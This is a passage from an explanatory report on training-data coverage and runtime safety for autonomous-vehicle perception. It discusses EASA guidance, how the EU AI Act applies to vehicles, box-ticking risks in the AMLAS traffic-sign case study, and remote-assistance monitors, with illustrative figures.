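The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to demanding full coverage. Stefani and colleagues quote its 2024 concept paper, which calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" with the necessary completeness and representativeness, but does not specify what level is necessary. An earlier report by EASA and the company Collins Aerospace proposed dividing the domain into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. It did not specify how finely to divide the domain, and the assessment in its case study consisted of looking at the distribution.

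Stefani and colleagues propose a strict rule that every relevant combination of intervals must contain at least one test scenario. Like any fixed percentage, this rule is easier to meet with fewer and coarser classes, which is a good reason for not having a universal threshold. Without one, however, an assessor has no outside benchmark, so the choice of classes needs as much scrutiny as the percentage.

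The EU AI Act is binding law, but Article 10 does not apply directly to ordinary road vehicles. The EU's type-approval regulation for motor vehicles, Regulation 2019/2144, is item 19 in the Act's list of product laws (Future of Life Institute, *Annex I*). It belongs to Section B of that list. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI systems in Section B products (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 10 did not apply under the original text either, which ETO reproduces.

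Article 10 can still influence vehicle rules indirectly. In the European Commission's consolidated text of the *EU AI Act*, *Article 109* adds a paragraph to the vehicle regulation. It says the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 10, "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, narrows "safety component" to systems that could harm the health and safety of people or property. A detector that triggers emergency braking would presumably qualify. Its manufacturer's training-data obligations will depend on those vehicle rules, which need not copy Article 10.

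### The box-ticking objection

Without an outside benchmark, a team can formally meet its data requirements and still learn little about safety. Critics of labelled coverage could find examples of this even in the AMLAS paper, which applies its method to an imagined traffic-sign detector for British roads.

One requirement is an equal number of images for every sign in the UK's Highway Code. The imagined team has too few images of warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so it balances the data by merging those signs into one class. This may be harmless, since drivers should respond to most of these signs similarly. But someone told only that the data are balanced would not know that the team redefined the classes and that some signs remain rare. Equal numbers also reflect risk poorly, because misreading a stop sign is usually more dangerous than misreading a deer warning.

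Another requirement is that the images contain only signs found on British roads. The team's images come from Germany, so the team removes the signs not used in Britain. This satisfies the requirement as worded but does not add any British sign that Germany lacks. The requirement for equal numbers would expose that gap, unless someone merged the missing sign with another.

The completeness requirement is to have samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. The values listed in the paper give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before the team removes any impossible ones. One image of each would satisfy the requirement as worded. When the team finds too few images with heavy rain, it adds synthetic ones, which count the same as real ones.

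As a safeguard, Paterson and colleagues require the team to explain in writing why its requirements are sufficient, log how it produced the data, and justify the results of its checks. A reviewer could use these documents to question the merged signs or the synthetic rain. Whether this prevents box-ticking depends on the reviewer's knowledge and independence, since a team can also write a justification as a formality.

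Teams should still measure coverage, although the objection is right that a coverage percentage should not be a goal in itself. Unless a team lists the classes, no one can tell from the documents that wheelchair users are missing. Banks and Ashmore, who also treat training data as a statement of requirements, identify nine areas in which a safety argument needs confidence in those data.

Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. They compare it with an established model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a combination of conditions is equivalent only to running the code. Training coverage is not strictly necessary for good performance, since a detector may work well on combinations absent from its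 training data. However, any claim of good performance requires some evidence about each critical class.

### What has to happen on the road

In the illustrative bound, unseen types contribute M · f. More data can reduce M, but only slowly when the remaining types are very rare. Engineers can instead reduce f by making the car safe in situations it was not trained for. Burton argues that a gap between estimated and actual risk is inevitable, and that engineers must compensate with cautious assurance methods or with protection elsewhere in the system. The SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, includes a similar objective in its guidance on autonomous systems: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated."

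One form of protection is a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and makes the car slow down, stop or request help from a remote operator. Koopman considers this remote assistance essential for robotaxis outside very restricted conditions. He thinks the industry has already accepted that it cannot train for every rare case, and now needs to show that the risk from the cases it has missed is acceptable. He names four conditions for remote assistance to work. The following result uses invented probabilities for them, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions were met.

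| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The car recognises that it needs help | 90% |
| The assistant understands the situation | 98% |
| There is enough time and control to resolve it | 95% |
| The assistant makes the right decision | 99% |
| All four | 83% |

If the car fails whenever one of these steps does, f falls from 1 to about 0.17, and the total in the risk bound falls from 0.001006 to about 0.00018. No amount of further testing on ordinary driving could achieve that. But if the car recognises only 90% of the situations in which it needs help, f cannot fall below 0.1, however good the assistants are. Koopman considers this recognition step a huge technical challenge, because networks tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar situations.

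Remote assistance can also be too slow. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene, and a car travelling at 40 km/h covers more than 220 metres in 20 seconds. If a child steps out from behind a van, the car has to brake by itself, and the assistant can only help it decide when to move again. Even then the assistant may be wrong, as in Austin, where one wrongly told a Waymo car that a stopped school bus had no active signals.

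False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose it flags 1% of ordinary scenarios in a fleet of 3,000 cars, each meeting 120 scenarios an hour. The assistants would receive 3,600 requests an hour, and at 30 seconds each, these would keep 30 people constantly busy. Koopman warns that many cars may need help at once, for example during a power cut. If all 3,000 cars needed help at the same time, the same 30 people would take 50 minutes to answer every request.

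The probabilities in the table would need their own evidence. The 90% is especially hard to support because a team cannot test its monitor on types of scenario that nobody has thought of. The team can remove some known classes from the training set, such as all wheelchair users, and check whether the monitor flags them, but this measures the monitor's performance only on classes that someone could name.

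Burton also suggests simplifying what the network has to do. If the car must avoid every obstacle, human or not, the detector no longer has to recognise a person behind a sheet of cardboard as a person. Lidar may detect something solid in the road, which is enough reason to brake. The car would also stop for some harmless objects, so the team would have to check the new rule against its limit for unnecessary braking.
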